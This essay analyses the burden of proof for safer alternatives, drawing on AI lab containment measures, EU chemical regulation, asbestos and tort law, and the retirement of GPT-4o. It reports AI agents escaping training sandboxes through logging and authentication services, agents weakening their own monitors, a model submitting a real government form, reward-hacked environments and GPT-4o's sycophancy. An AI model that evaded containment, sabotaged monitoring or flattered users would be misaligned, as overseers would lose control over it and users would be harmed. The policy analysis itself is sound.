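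OpenAI announced these measures on 23 October, but they did not create an air gap. OpenAI's researchers still run experiments remotely, while the models can access only an offline environment, according to Clubic. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that after the July breach the company kept some outside connections for metrics, logging and authentication. The attacking agents found weaknesses in almost all of those services and used them to gain limited internet access. OpenAI has since patched software and tightened its network restrictions. The company says complete isolation isn't feasible because some monitoring and testing needs outside connections, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*.

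OpenAI could still claim that it had no alternative, but only for a handful of connections with named purposes, each of which its engineers could examine and repair. It no longer needed to let models browse real websites. An outsider can assess this narrower claim more easily than a general statement that training requires the internet.

OpenAI intends to keep the restriction only until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company didn't explain what those improvements would look like. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) repeats that training without live access was the responsible approach and acknowledges that the company's safety requirements slow its releases. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, the same post describes a control that can stop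 a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order. That would have cut the September escape short only if somebody had given the order promptly. A useful condition for restoring access would probably cover both how quickly someone orders a stop and how quickly the control carries it out.

### Anthropic's restriction on evaluations

On 9 October, Anthropic extended its existing restrictions to end live internet access in all internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, the company moved some public evaluations offline and discontinued others. Its rule covers tests, whereas OpenAI's centres on training. For training, Anthropic is removing or repairing environments that reward models for working around restrictions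 on their tools.

Anthropic's condition for ending the restriction is more specific than OpenAI's because it states what the company has to demonstrate, but it sets no threshold. Anthropic tested its detection and blocking tools on the cases it had reported, and they blocked every one. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, since the company already knew what those cases looked like. A harder test would use attempts that the engineers who built the tools had never seen.

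Anthropic might prefer a complete cutoff to offering copies alongside the live web because a copy gives much less protection if the model can fall back on the original. In one of the October cases, Search Engine Journal reports, an unreleased model was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, and the model submitted the real form.

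### Stopping before a replacement is ready

OpenAI's July pause and Anthropic's discontinued evaluations are examples of stopping, while the offline world is a substitute. In practice, both companies combined stopping with substitution, and the order in which they did so matters.

Suppose a developer runs 100 tests on the live web. It can move 60 to cached pages this week and another 30 within two months, but the last 10 depend on live sites. If it waits until it can replace every test, all 100 stay online indefinitely. If it moves each test as soon as a copy is ready, 40 stay online after this week and 10 after two months. If it disconnects everything now, it loses 30 tests for up to two months and 10 permanently, but it immediately ends the planned contact with outside systems.

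The argument for disconnecting first is strongest when the developer can't tell how much harm it is causing. Anthropic took about ten weeks to find the police tip, so in October it had little reason to be confident that it had found every similar case. That made it hard to judge whether the value of continuing outweighed the harm.

But an evaluation is often also a safety measure. Anthropic learned how Claude behaves on real websites by reading transcripts of such tests, and a company that drops the tests may know less about a model it is about to release. OpenAI's approach to the August pauses reduces this problem somewhat. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority in the move to secured environments, so the research the public most needs should have been interrupted for less time.

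### Whether a copy of the web is good enough

According to Engadget, OpenAI says that live access isn't necessary for training or for "most evaluation". Even so, models trained offline may still turn out worse. UNN, citing TechCrunch, reports that nobody yet knows how effective the approach will be compared with the open internet. To test this directly, researchers could train two copies of the same model with equal computing power, one on live sites and one on cached pages, and then test both on websites that neither had seen. The result could depend on the skill. Finding a fact in saved pages is probably much the same as finding it online, but a site that changes its prices or rejects a form is harder to copy.

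OpenAI's conduct is some evidence that the loss is bearable. The company sells browsing agents and wants them to be good, yet it was still defending offline training seven weeks after training resumed. That supports the claim that offline training is good enough to continue, which is a weaker standard than "equally efficacious" in the American rules on pathogen research. The evidence that the containment works also comes from OpenAI, and ilSoftware.it's *OpenAI ha deciso* cautions that it isn't independent verification.

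The change doesn't apply to released products. On 29 September, during the training pause, OpenAI published *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), about always-on agents that each have their own computer and work across the apps a user connects. *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that OpenAI relies more on sandboxing during training, when it is less certain of a model's behaviour, and more on alignment and system-level controls afterwards. Those later controls have had failures too. Clubic reports that in early October two agents doing ordinary programming work inside OpenAI weakened the systems monitoring them.

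A cached web can't replace live access for these products as it did for training. An agent can learn to book a train ticket on a saved copy of the railway's website, but it needs the live site to actually buy one for a passenger.

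## Who must prove that no safer alternative exists

Before OpenAI trained its models on saved web pages, nobody could have proved that the method would work well enough. The performance of many substitutes is similarly uncertain until somebody uses them at scale, and few companies will pay for that while they are allowed to keep using the old method. The side that has to resolve the uncertainty therefore tends to lose, so the outcome often depends on who bears the burden of proof.

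Suppose the evidence suggests a 60% chance that the boiler firm's repair-manual tool could replace its chat model. If critics must show with 90% confidence that a substitute exists, they fail and the firm keeps the model. If the firm must show with 90% confidence that none exists, it fails and has to withdraw the model. Under a "more likely than not" standard, the critics would win whoever had the burden of proof. Who has the burden matters most when the standard is high and the evidence is thin, which is usual with a new technology.

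### The European rule for hazardous chemicals

The EU's REACH regulation puts the burden of proof on the company. Once the EU has put a substance of very high concern on its authorisation list, nobody may sell or use it after a set date without permission. If a company shows that it adequately controls the risk, the European Commission has to grant permission. Otherwise, Article 60(4) allows permission only if the social and economic benefits of the use outweigh its risk and there is no suitable alternative. Under Article 60(5), the Commission must consider whether switching would reduce the overall risk and whether it would be technically and economically feasible for the applicant.

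The leading case concerned two lead chromate pigments, one yellow and one red, used in paint for bridges, machinery and road markings. They can cause cancer and harm reproduction. A company called DCC Maastricht applied to sell them for six uses. During the review, two member states and Norway said that nobody in their countries used the pigments for yellow road markings, and one of those states had banned that use 20 years earlier. The Commission still authorised all six uses in 2016, on condition that companies used the pigments only where nothing else would perform well enough. It also told the companies using them to submit evidence about alternatives by mid-2017.

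Sweden challenged the decision, and the EU's General Court annulled it in 2019 (case T-837/16). The court held that if uncertainty remained about alternatives, the applicant had not met its burden of proof and could not receive an authorisation. The Commission appealed and lost on that point in *Commission v Sweden* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2021). The higher court held that the condition on performance was not a real restriction, because it only repeated what Article 60(4) already required. The Commission's request for evidence about alternatives after it had granted permission also showed that it didn't yet know whether there were any.

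The Commission admitted that alternatives to the pigments were on the market but argued that none performed as well. It said it had allowed for no loss of performance. The court replied that such a threshold would be unlawful because it would tend to prevent the replacement that REACH exists to promote. The court's position is the opposite of the "equally efficacious" standard in the American rules on pathogen research.

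A second case, C-144/21, concerned chromium trioxide, a carcinogen used in metal plating. According to the University of Copenhagen's *MRF 2023.94* (2023), a Danish case note, the Court of Justice annulled the authorisation for several uses because the risk assessment and the information on alternatives were inadequate. The European Commission's guidance on the ruling, *European Court of Justice Judgment in Case C-144/21* (2025), tells applicants to describe each use precisely enough for a meaningful comparison, without phrases such as "various items" or "for demanding sectors". They must also justify each function and level of performance they need.

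A company can hide replaceable uses by describing them too broadly, just as it can exclude substitutes by describing a use too narrowly. Suppose an application covers 100 plated products, and an alternative coating would work for 70 of them. If the company describes the use as "plating for demanding sectors", it can point to the other 30 and truthfully say that the alternative doesn't meet the sector's needs. An AI developer could do the same by describing its use as "frontier training". After its July breach, OpenAI avoided this problem by examining its workloads one at a time.

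These rulings counted doubt against the applicant, but they didn't end the use of either substance. DCC Maastricht had applied on time, so REACH let it keep selling its pigments until the Commission decided. Simply annulling the authorisation would have restored that right and removed the limits of 2,100 tonnes a year for one pigment and 900 for the other. The court therefore kept the annulled decision in force to protect health. In the chromium case, it did so for one year, until 20 April 2024. The Commission had not made a new decision by then, so companies covered by the original application could continue using the chemical without the old authorisation's conditions. The replacement decision was still pending in May 2025. Putting the burden of proof on the applicant protects people much less if the applicant can keep using or selling the substance while the authority decides.

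### Available in general, or feasible for this applicant

An alternative may be feasible for an industry but not for one company in it. The European Commission's *Assessment of Alternatives* (2020), a note on the lead chromate ruling, explains how the General Court dealt with this. An alternative is suitable "in general" if it is safer, technically and economically feasible in the EU, and available in practice, including in sufficient quantity. A method still under development doesn't qualify, even at an advanced stage. The authority then asks whether the alternative is feasible for the particular applicant.

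If no suitable alternative exists in general, the second condition of Article 60(4) is met. If one exists and the applicant can use it, the authority must refuse permission. If one exists but the applicant can't use it, the authority may still grant permission, provided the benefits outweigh the risk and the applicant submits a substitution plan, a dated list of the steps it will take to switch.

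The same distinction would be useful for live internet access. OpenAI has shown that a large developer can train browsing models on saved pages, but a start-up with ten employees might be unable to build and secure such a system. Under a rule like the EU's, the start-up could claim only that it couldn't yet use an alternative, not that none existed, and it would have to say when it would start using one. It might be able to rent an offline environment from another company, for example.

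Oddly, the rule requires an applicant to submit a plan if an alternative exists that the applicant can't yet use, but not if nobody has an alternative. This makes sense if the plan is a schedule for adopting a known method. However, the rule requires the least from applicants in fields where nobody has researched alternatives, and those fields need the research most.

### The American asbestos ban

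American law put the burden of proof on the regulator. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to restrict chemicals that posed an unreasonable risk. *Three Years After* (McLean, 2020), a history of the law, reports that a Senate committee had named asbestos among the dangerous chemicals in wide use before Congress passed the act. In 1989, after about ten years of work, the EPA banned almost all asbestos products in stages.

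In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), a federal appeals court struck down most of the EPA's asbestos ban. The law then required the agency to use the least burdensome measure that would give adequate protection. The agency had compared its ban with doing nothing further, but the court said it should have started with the mildest option, such as warning labels, and worked upwards, weighing the costs and benefits of each. The agency therefore had to rule out alternatives to the ban, whereas in Europe the company had to rule out alternatives to the hazard.

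The court also faulted the EPA for failing to evaluate the harm that substitutes might do. Once companies had produced credible evidence that some substitutes were toxic, or that brakes without asbestos might stop a car less well, the agency had to address that evidence, though the court didn't expect it to find and test every substitute.

The second criticism is much stronger than the first. If a new brake lining saves some mechanics from cancer but causes more road deaths, banning the old one makes things worse, and an agency should find that out before it imposes the ban. Requiring an agency to assess every milder measure is harder to defend, because there is always another combination of labels, limits and partial bans. After the ruling, the EPA did not complete another ban on an existing chemical under that part of the law until Congress amended it. The agency had other difficulties,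 so the ruling probably explains only part of the delay.

In 2016, Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement from the law. The EPA now decides, without considering costs, whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk. If it does, the agency must regulate it so that it no longer does. When the EPA proposes a ban, it must still consider, as far as practicable, whether feasible and safer alternatives will be reasonably available when the ban takes effect. It uses the answer partly to set the length of the transition, and it can grant time-limited exemptions for critical uses.

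The EPA therefore still has to prove the risk, but uncertainty about alternatives no longer defeats a ban as easily. The lack of a substitute now affects when a ban takes effect more than whether the EPA can impose one. In March 2024, the EPA used the amended law to ban the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported.

### Proving a safer design after an injury

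In American product-liability law, the injured person usually has to prove that a safer alternative existed. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, calls a design defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The injured person doesn't have to build the alternative, since an expert's testimony that it was practical can be enough.

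If a customer is burned after following the boiler firm's instructions for relighting a pilot light, she could propose the filter for reports of a gas smell as a safer alternative. The filter would be a mitigation if the practice were defined as "running the chat model", but in court it is a different design of the same product, so the lack of a replacement for the whole model wouldn't defeat her claim.

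She would have much more trouble if she blamed the training method. Her expert might need the supplier's training data, test results and computing power to show that a different kind of reinforcement learning would have produced an equally useful but safer model. She probably couldn't run that comparison herself, though the supplier could.

The *Restatement* makes an exception for designs that are **manifestly unreasonable**, meaning that they are very dangerous and have so little value that no sensible person would sell them. The injured person can then win without proposing an alternative. One of its examples is a toy gun that fires hard pellets capable of injuring children. A gun that fires soft pellets or water would normally count as a safer alternative, but not if the maker defines the product as "a realistic toy gun that fires hard pellets". The exception prevents the maker from winning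 just by defining it that way. The exception is narrow and would be difficult to apply to a general-purpose chatbot that many people find useful.

Some states use different rules. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court held that once an injured person shows that a product's design caused the injury, the maker may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The feasibility of a safer design is one factor in that comparison. The court reasoned that the maker usually has the technical evidence. In *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), another asbestos case, the Florida Supreme Court declined to require proof of a reasonable alternative design. In Florida, an injured person can win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

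Florida law governed *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the best-known chatbot case. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to a chatbot on the company's app, killed himself. She alleged design faults, including characters made to seem like real people and a lack of proper age checks. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas or expressions in the conversations.

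That distinction makes it easier to identify alternatives. A company can keep its chatbots and add age checks, limits on what a character may claim to be, and a way to report dangerous conversations. But the judge ruled before any trial and had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true, so Garcia had not yet had to prove that any of these features would have saved her son. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case is weak evidence of how a jury would decide a dispute about alternatives.

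Other families have sued OpenAI in California over deaths and injuries they link to ChatGPT. If a court there treats ChatGPT as a product and applies *Barker*, OpenAI could have to justify the design once a family proves that it caused the harm. In a state that follows the *Restatement* strictly, the family would have to show what OpenAI should have built instead.

### What OpenAI asks its own teams to prove

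In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI proposed that its research teams should have to justify training in advance, with structured safety documentation required before any frontier RL run continues. The company hopes these documents will eventually be as rigorous as safety cases in other industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy, whereas OpenAI's guidelines apply the idea to training.

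*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese financial journalist 卜, gives the fullest account of the guidelines. After a team writes its safety case, someone else looks for flaws in it, assesses the risk independently, and writes a dissenting report. The team must respond. A group of senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then reviews the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI also wants a plan for pausing every affected run if a new security flaw undermines the case.

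These rules put the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, and the individual vetoes make that burden heavier. The team has to prove claims about its safeguards, which The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* groups into training the model to behave as intended, containing it, and monitoring it. But neither account describes a requirement to show that no safer training method would suffice.

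This is stricter than the no-alternative argument in one respect, because a team with poor monitoring can't get approval by saying there is no other way to train the model. But it is also more lenient, because it can allow an avoidable risk. Suppose a team with excellent monitoring trains on live websites when saved pages would teach the same skills. The team could still pass if the leaders judge the remaining risk acceptable. OpenAI currently prevents this with a separate rule against live access in frontier training, but such a rule covers only alternatives that somebody has already thought of.

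The guidelines address alternatives indirectly. Under them, teams should use AI agents to find and repair training tasks that reward cheating, which is close to replacing a risky method with a safer one. The dissenting report could also propose a different method. OpenAI could make this more reliable by requiring the report's writer to name the safest method that might work and the team to explain why it chose another.

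British workplace-safety law shows that a safety argument can cover alternatives. Employers must reduce many risks as far as is reasonably practicable. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, an employer tried for breaching such a duty must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. Where the duty is to use the best practicable means, it must prove that there was no better practicable means. An employer can't meet that burden by showing only that its guard rails were sound.

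The September guidelines cover RL training only. By November, OpenAI also required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and from there to public release. On 30 November, the company proposed a similar burden for the whole industry. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that, under the proposal, developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, starting with the ability to monitor a model's behaviour reliably. The proposal states that never building superintelligence would be better than giving up humanity's control over its future. It therefore accepts in principle that a developer might have to stop even without an alternative to the system.

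### Weighing the two errors

An authority that is unsure whether a safer alternative exists can mistakenly allow a hazard that has one or stop the use of a method that has none. The better burden of proof is the one that leads to less total harm from these two mistakes.

Suppose a regulator is considering whether to order the boiler firm to switch off its chat model, which gives five dangerous replies a month. If a good substitute exists, the order makes the firm install it, and the number falls to one, which prevents four a month. If none exists, customers try to repair their own boilers and there are eight dangerous acts a month, or three more than before. If *p* is the probability that a substitute exists, the order reduces expected harm when:

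4*p* > 3(1 − *p*)

The regulator should therefore act when *p* is above 3/7, or about 43%. If the firm had to prove with 90% confidence that no substitute existed, the regulator would act even when *p* was 20%, and the expected number of dangerous acts would rise by 1.6 a month. If critics had to prove with 90% confidence that a substitute did exist, the regulator would leave the model on even when *p* was 80%, forgoing an expected reduction of 2.6 dangerous acts a month. Either rule can do harm if the standard is too high.

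The calculation changes if one mistake lasts longer than the other. People notice quickly when they lose a service, but a replaceable hazard can continue for years because nobody tests the replacement. Suppose the regulator would discover and reverse a mistaken shutdown within two months, but the shutdown would lead to six extra dangerous acts. A mistaken permission would last three years and lead to 144. The regulator should then order a shutdown whenever the chance that a safer substitute exists is above 4% (6 out of 150). This is a strong argument for putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, provided that a mistaken shutdown is easy to reverse.

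Stopping a risky activity often can't be undone. A chemical company that closes its only plant may never reopen it, and a patient who loses the only effective medicine may die before the regulator reverses its decision. Pausing a training run is usually easier to undo. OpenAI resumed training 11 days after its September pause, although it couldn't recover the lost time. Wrongly allowing a developer to publish a model's weights can't be undone, so the developer should have the heavier burden of proof.

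The burden of proof also affects whether substitutes get developed. If a rule resolves doubt in favour of the existing method, a company that spends money on a safer one may find that its customers have no reason to switch. The Swedish Chemicals Agency's *The Court of Justice of the European Union supports Sweden* (2019) welcomed the lead chromate ruling partly because it was good for companies already developing less dangerous alternatives. A company that benefits from not finding a substitute may also prefer not to look, and requiring it to show that it has looked gives it a reason to do so.

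### Whether anyone can prove a negative

One objection to putting the burden on the company is that nobody can prove that something doesn't exist. The Commission made this argument in the lead chromate appeal, where it said that the General Court had set an impossible standard of proof, because new information can always overturn a scientific assessment.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the law didn't require absolute certainty. The Commission could authorise a use when the remaining uncertainty was negligible, as long as it had examined the matter in detail and checked enough reliable information. It could not rely on unconfirmed assumptions. In the pigment case, one respondent to the public consultation had said that alternatives were available for all the uses under certain conditions, and the Commission had never explained why companies couldn't use the alternatives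 Sweden had identified.

This reply works because a company can prove that it has searched, even if it can't prove that no safer method exists. Another person can check the statement "We tested these six methods in March, and each failed for the reason given", whereas "No safer method exists anywhere" is a claim about everything anyone might invent. For the boiler firm, an adequate record would describe the function without naming the model, give the number of customers who need a same-day answer, and include test results for the menu, the phone line and the repair-manual tool, separately and together. It would also include any methods that outsiders had suggested. The Commission's 2025 guidance takes the same approach to customers' preferences. An applicant that says customers won't accept a different coating must provide solid evidence, and must have tried to explain to them why it wants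 to switch.

A developer can't test every alternative on its largest model, but it can start with smaller models. In August 2026, OpenAI used smaller training runs to assess its models' behaviour and validate its safeguards while its largest planned run stayed on hold. A developer could also use smaller runs to compare training methods. The results might not hold for a larger model, so a good record would include the size of the tests and the developer's reasons for expecting the conclusion to carry over.

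A company can also search badly on purpose by testing alternatives that it expects to fail. The best protection is to take suggestions from outsiders, since a firm that sells a substitute has a strong incentive to mention it. Outsiders have a harder time suggesting alternatives for AI training because developers keep their methods secret. A dissenting employee or an outside evaluator with confidential access could suggest some, though an employee has less to gain from embarrassing the company than a competitor does.

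The more serious difficulty is that the regulator has to read the records. After the chromium ruling, the Commission found 12 pending applications incomplete, mostly because the applicants hadn't justified the function or level of performance they needed, and it sent them back for more information. It also acknowledged considerable delays, because it was receiving far more applications than the system could handle. An AI regulator that demanded a documented search for every training run could soon have the same backlog. The regulator would do better to reserve the full requirement for the largest runs and the most dangerous practices, where the harm from one avoidable mistake could far outweigh the burden of the paperwork.

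## What stopping would cost

A company could still stop even if it has proved that no safer alternative exists. The no-alternative argument therefore needs its fourth premise, that stopping without a replacement would do more harm than the hazard does. That harm is easy to misjudge, because stopping causes several kinds of loss, and some of them would occur no matter when the practice ended.

### Who bears the cost

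Most obviously, stopping would deprive users of the system's benefits until something replaces it. The company would also lose revenue, but that should not count for much against harm to the public.

Far fewer people depend on the system enough to be harmed by losing it. Most users of a withdrawn chatbot switch to another, but a few have built a business or a daily routine around it. In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a clinical psychologist expected healthy users to cope with the loss, but thought that the most attached might grieve as they would for a friend.

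When a company withdraws a model, some users move to something worse. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that when OpenAI was about to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, some users tried to rebuild it themselves through the API, which lets programmers build on OpenAI's models. A home-made version probably lacks some of ChatGPT's safeguards, so the hazard may continue where OpenAI is less likely to notice it.

Stopping can also end safety research that would have helped future users. OpenAI argues in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that real-world use helps it find problems its tests miss. A developer can avoid part of this loss by keeping a withdrawn model available to researchers. Wu (2026) reports in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that OpenAI removed the continuously updated version of GPT-4o from its API four days after the model's retirement. By August it had not published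 a fixed copy of that version, so outside researchers had only versions older than the one people had been using in ChatGPT.

### A break-even model

Suppose a practice yields benefit *b* and harm *h* each month. Stopping with no replacement has a one-off cost *c*, and a substitute will arrive in *T* months. Continuing until then gives a net result of *T*(*b* − *h*), and stopping now gives −*c*. Continuing is better when:

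*T*(*b* − *h*) > −*c*

If the benefit *b* is greater than the harm *h*, continuing is better than stopping, even if no substitute ever arrives. The benefits justify the practice, and the lack of a substitute matters only because a better option would remove that justification.

If *h* is greater than *b*, every month of continuing does net harm, and the only reason to go on is to avoid the one-off cost. Continuing is then justified only while:

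*T* < *c*/(*h* − *b*)

With *b* = 5, *h* = 8 and *c* = 12, the practice does 3 units of net harm a month, and the limit on waiting for a substitute is four months. If the substitute is due in two months, continuing does 6 units of net harm and stopping does 12. If it is due in six months, continuing does 18, so the company should stop now.

If a practice does more harm than good, a longer wait for a safer replacement is a stronger reason to stop, and the best excuse for continuing is that the replacement is almost ready. Developers argue nearly the opposite when they say "nothing safer exists, and nothing is in sight" to strengthen their case for continuing.

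The answer also depends on what users do next. If they switch to another product and a quarter of the harm continues there, stopping prevents 6 units a month instead of 8, and the limit rises from four months to 12. If they also keep a quarter of the benefit, the limit is a little over five months.

The formula overstates the benefit of waiting when people are attached to the old system itself, because it assumes that waiting for the substitute avoids all of *c*. These people will be upset by the switch even if the new system is excellent. If 9 of the 12 units would occur anyway, waiting avoids only 3, and the limit falls to one month.

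### What the model leaves out

The limit depends on the difference between two numbers nobody knows precisely. If the monthly harm is 6 instead of 8, the limit is 12 months, and if it is 11, the limit is 2 months, so a company that wants to continue can probably find an estimate that would justify continuing.

Uncertainty about when the substitute will arrive can change the best plan. Suppose the substitute is equally likely to take one month or 11. The average wait is six months, so under the formula, the company should stop now and lose 12. But it could continue for one month and stop if the substitute hasn't arrived. It would certainly lose 3 and have a 50% chance of losing another 12, for an expected loss of 9. That is better than stopping now or waiting as long as it takes, provided the company really does stop after a month.

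The substitute may not arrive on schedule. If it is always three months away, continuing will look better under the formula at every review, because three months is less than the four-month break-even point. After a year the practice will have done 36 units of net harm, three times what stopping at the start would have cost. A company should base its estimate of *T* on how late its earlier forecasts were, as well as on what its engineers now expect.

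The model also adds everyone's gains and losses together, so its result is the same whether or not the people at risk are the ones who benefit. And it assumes later gains can make up for any loss, but no amount of convenience in later months makes up for a death.

### Three withdrawals of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and by Wu's count it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. OpenAI withdrew one version in April 2025, removed the whole model from ChatGPT that August, brought it back, and retired it in February 2026.

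The April withdrawal concerned *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them against their interest. OpenAI reports that an update completed on 25 April made GPT-4o validate doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions. The company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which seems to have weakened the main reward that kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because a small trial with users had gone well. Two days after the launch, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

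Here *T* was about a day and *c* was close to zero, so OpenAI had no reason to keep the update running. The old version was a substitute only for the update, and The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* notes that the old version was still sycophantic.

In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5. Users protested, and within days the company restored the old model for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming, and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

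It is not entirely clear whether GPT-5 was already a safer substitute for GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) reports that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor responses than GPT-4o in mental-health emergencies. Although the August version of GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o, it still had a lot of room for improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives it only 0.273 out of 1 on a deliberately difficult mental-health test and 0.507 on emotional reliance, compared with 0.926 and 0.976 for an October version.

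#### The evidence of harm

The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI officials found GPT-4o's potential for harm difficult to contain. A victim-support group, the Human Line Project, had compiled about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most of them involving GPT-4o, and families had filed lawsuits. These cases are serious, but they can't show that GPT-4o was more dangerous than other models, because it was the default for so long that most cases would probably involve it anyway.

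A comparison by clinicians is better evidence. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to people in serious difficulty and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers from the October version of GPT-5 than from the earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI ran the comparison itself, and it chose hard conversations, so the result doesn't measure the rate of harm in ordinary use. The difference still matters at ChatGPT's scale, because OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning.

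For *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) ran 14 scripted conversations through GPT-4o and two later models. GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini scored almost the same for empathy. GPT-5-mini was better at detecting a crisis (9.20 out of 10 against 8.41) and somewhat worse at avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 against 9.70). In a conversation with a minor who was self-harming, GPT-4o scored only 3.6 for crisis detection in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. The evidence is modest, because a language model did the scoring and GPT-5-mini isn't the model OpenAI offered paying users in place of GPT-4o. But it suggests the newer models reduced the most dangerous failures without improving on everything.

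#### The evidence of attachment

In this case it was the users who argued that there was no alternative. Wu analysed 61,846 #keep4o posts. Of those that gave a reason for keeping the model, 28% said that nothing else was an adequate replacement, and 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), Lai studied 1,482 English posts from August 2025 and found signs of emotional attachment in about 27% and dependence for work in about 13%. Few users described moving to another service. Lai suggests that many saw their companion as inseparable from GPT-4o, so that nothing else could have replaced it.

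Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, and a campaign's hashtag attracts the people who object most. But some of the losses users feared were large. One man told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI retires ChatGPT-4o, leaving loyal users grappling with loss* quoted a woman with ADHD who had relied on an AI companion for everyday routines as well as emotional support.

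OpenAI justified retiring GPT-4o in February partly by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts that at about 100,000 people, and according to The Decoder it could be hundreds of thousands. The share was small partly because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers. It also doesn't measure how much each user would lose, which was the subject of the dispute.

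#### Whether OpenAI waited too long

Restoring GPT-4o in August seems defensible as a short-term measure. OpenAI had given users almost no chance to prepare, and the first version of GPT-5 handled emotional conversations poorly in the company's own tests. From September, OpenAI moved sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to safer models, which should have reduced *h*.

The case for keeping GPT-4o was weaker after October, when a much safer model was available, but OpenAI kept it for another four months. OpenAI says it was improving the warmth and creative abilities of later models, so the length of *T* depends on what the substitute is needed for. A substitute that could safely answer someone in distress arrived in October. OpenAI thinks a substitute for warm conversation had arrived by January, but many of the protesters think it never did.

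Meanwhile, subscribers could become more attached, which would make *c* larger. Altman had promised in October to keep the model for paying adults, The Decoder reports, so they had little reason to prepare. They got about two weeks' notice. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could keep using it in custom chatbots until 3 April. A better plan would have been to close the model to new users in August and announce a final date, which would have limited the harm from stopping without suddenly ending anyone's access.

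Some of the cost was unavoidable. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reports that the campaign to save GPT-4o was still going eight months after the model's retirement, and that one supporter wanted OpenAI to publish its weights. That would give everyone their companion back, but nobody could withdraw the model again. In November, Blake's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026) described similar distress over a much newer model. Retiring any popular model probably hurts some people, so a developer that waits until it can do so painlessly may never retire one.

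### Mental-health chatbots and the choice of baseline

Companies and researchers often defend mental-health chatbots by arguing that many people have no therapist. Nicholas Jacobson, a Dartmouth researcher who helped develop one, has estimated that the United States has 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. For someone who can't get an appointment, a chatbot that sometimes fails might well be better than nothing, though that depends on the evidence. The comparison with nothing doesn't fit people who could get other help.

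The best-known evidence is the 2025 trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot that Dartmouth researchers built and trained on mental-health dialogues curated by experts. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. According to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, the researchers randomly assigned 106 of them to receive Therabot for four weeks, with daily prompts to use it, and the other 104 to a waiting list.

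Landes reports in *Therabot Trial Demonstrates Promising Mental Health Benefits in First AI Therapy Study* that depression symptoms fell by up to 51%. That figure compares users with their own earlier scores, and people on the waiting list improved too. After four weeks, average depression scores had fallen by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points without it. The difference of 3.5 points is the better estimate of the chatbot's effect.

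Therabot did well compared with no care. That comparison is realistic for many of its users, since *World's first therapy chatbot proves AI can provide ‘gold-standard’ care* in The Brighter Side of News reports that nearly 75% were receiving no other treatment. But people on a waiting list know they aren't getting help, so some of Therabot's advantage may come from attention and hope. Also, 106 users are too few to reveal a harm that affects one person in a thousand.

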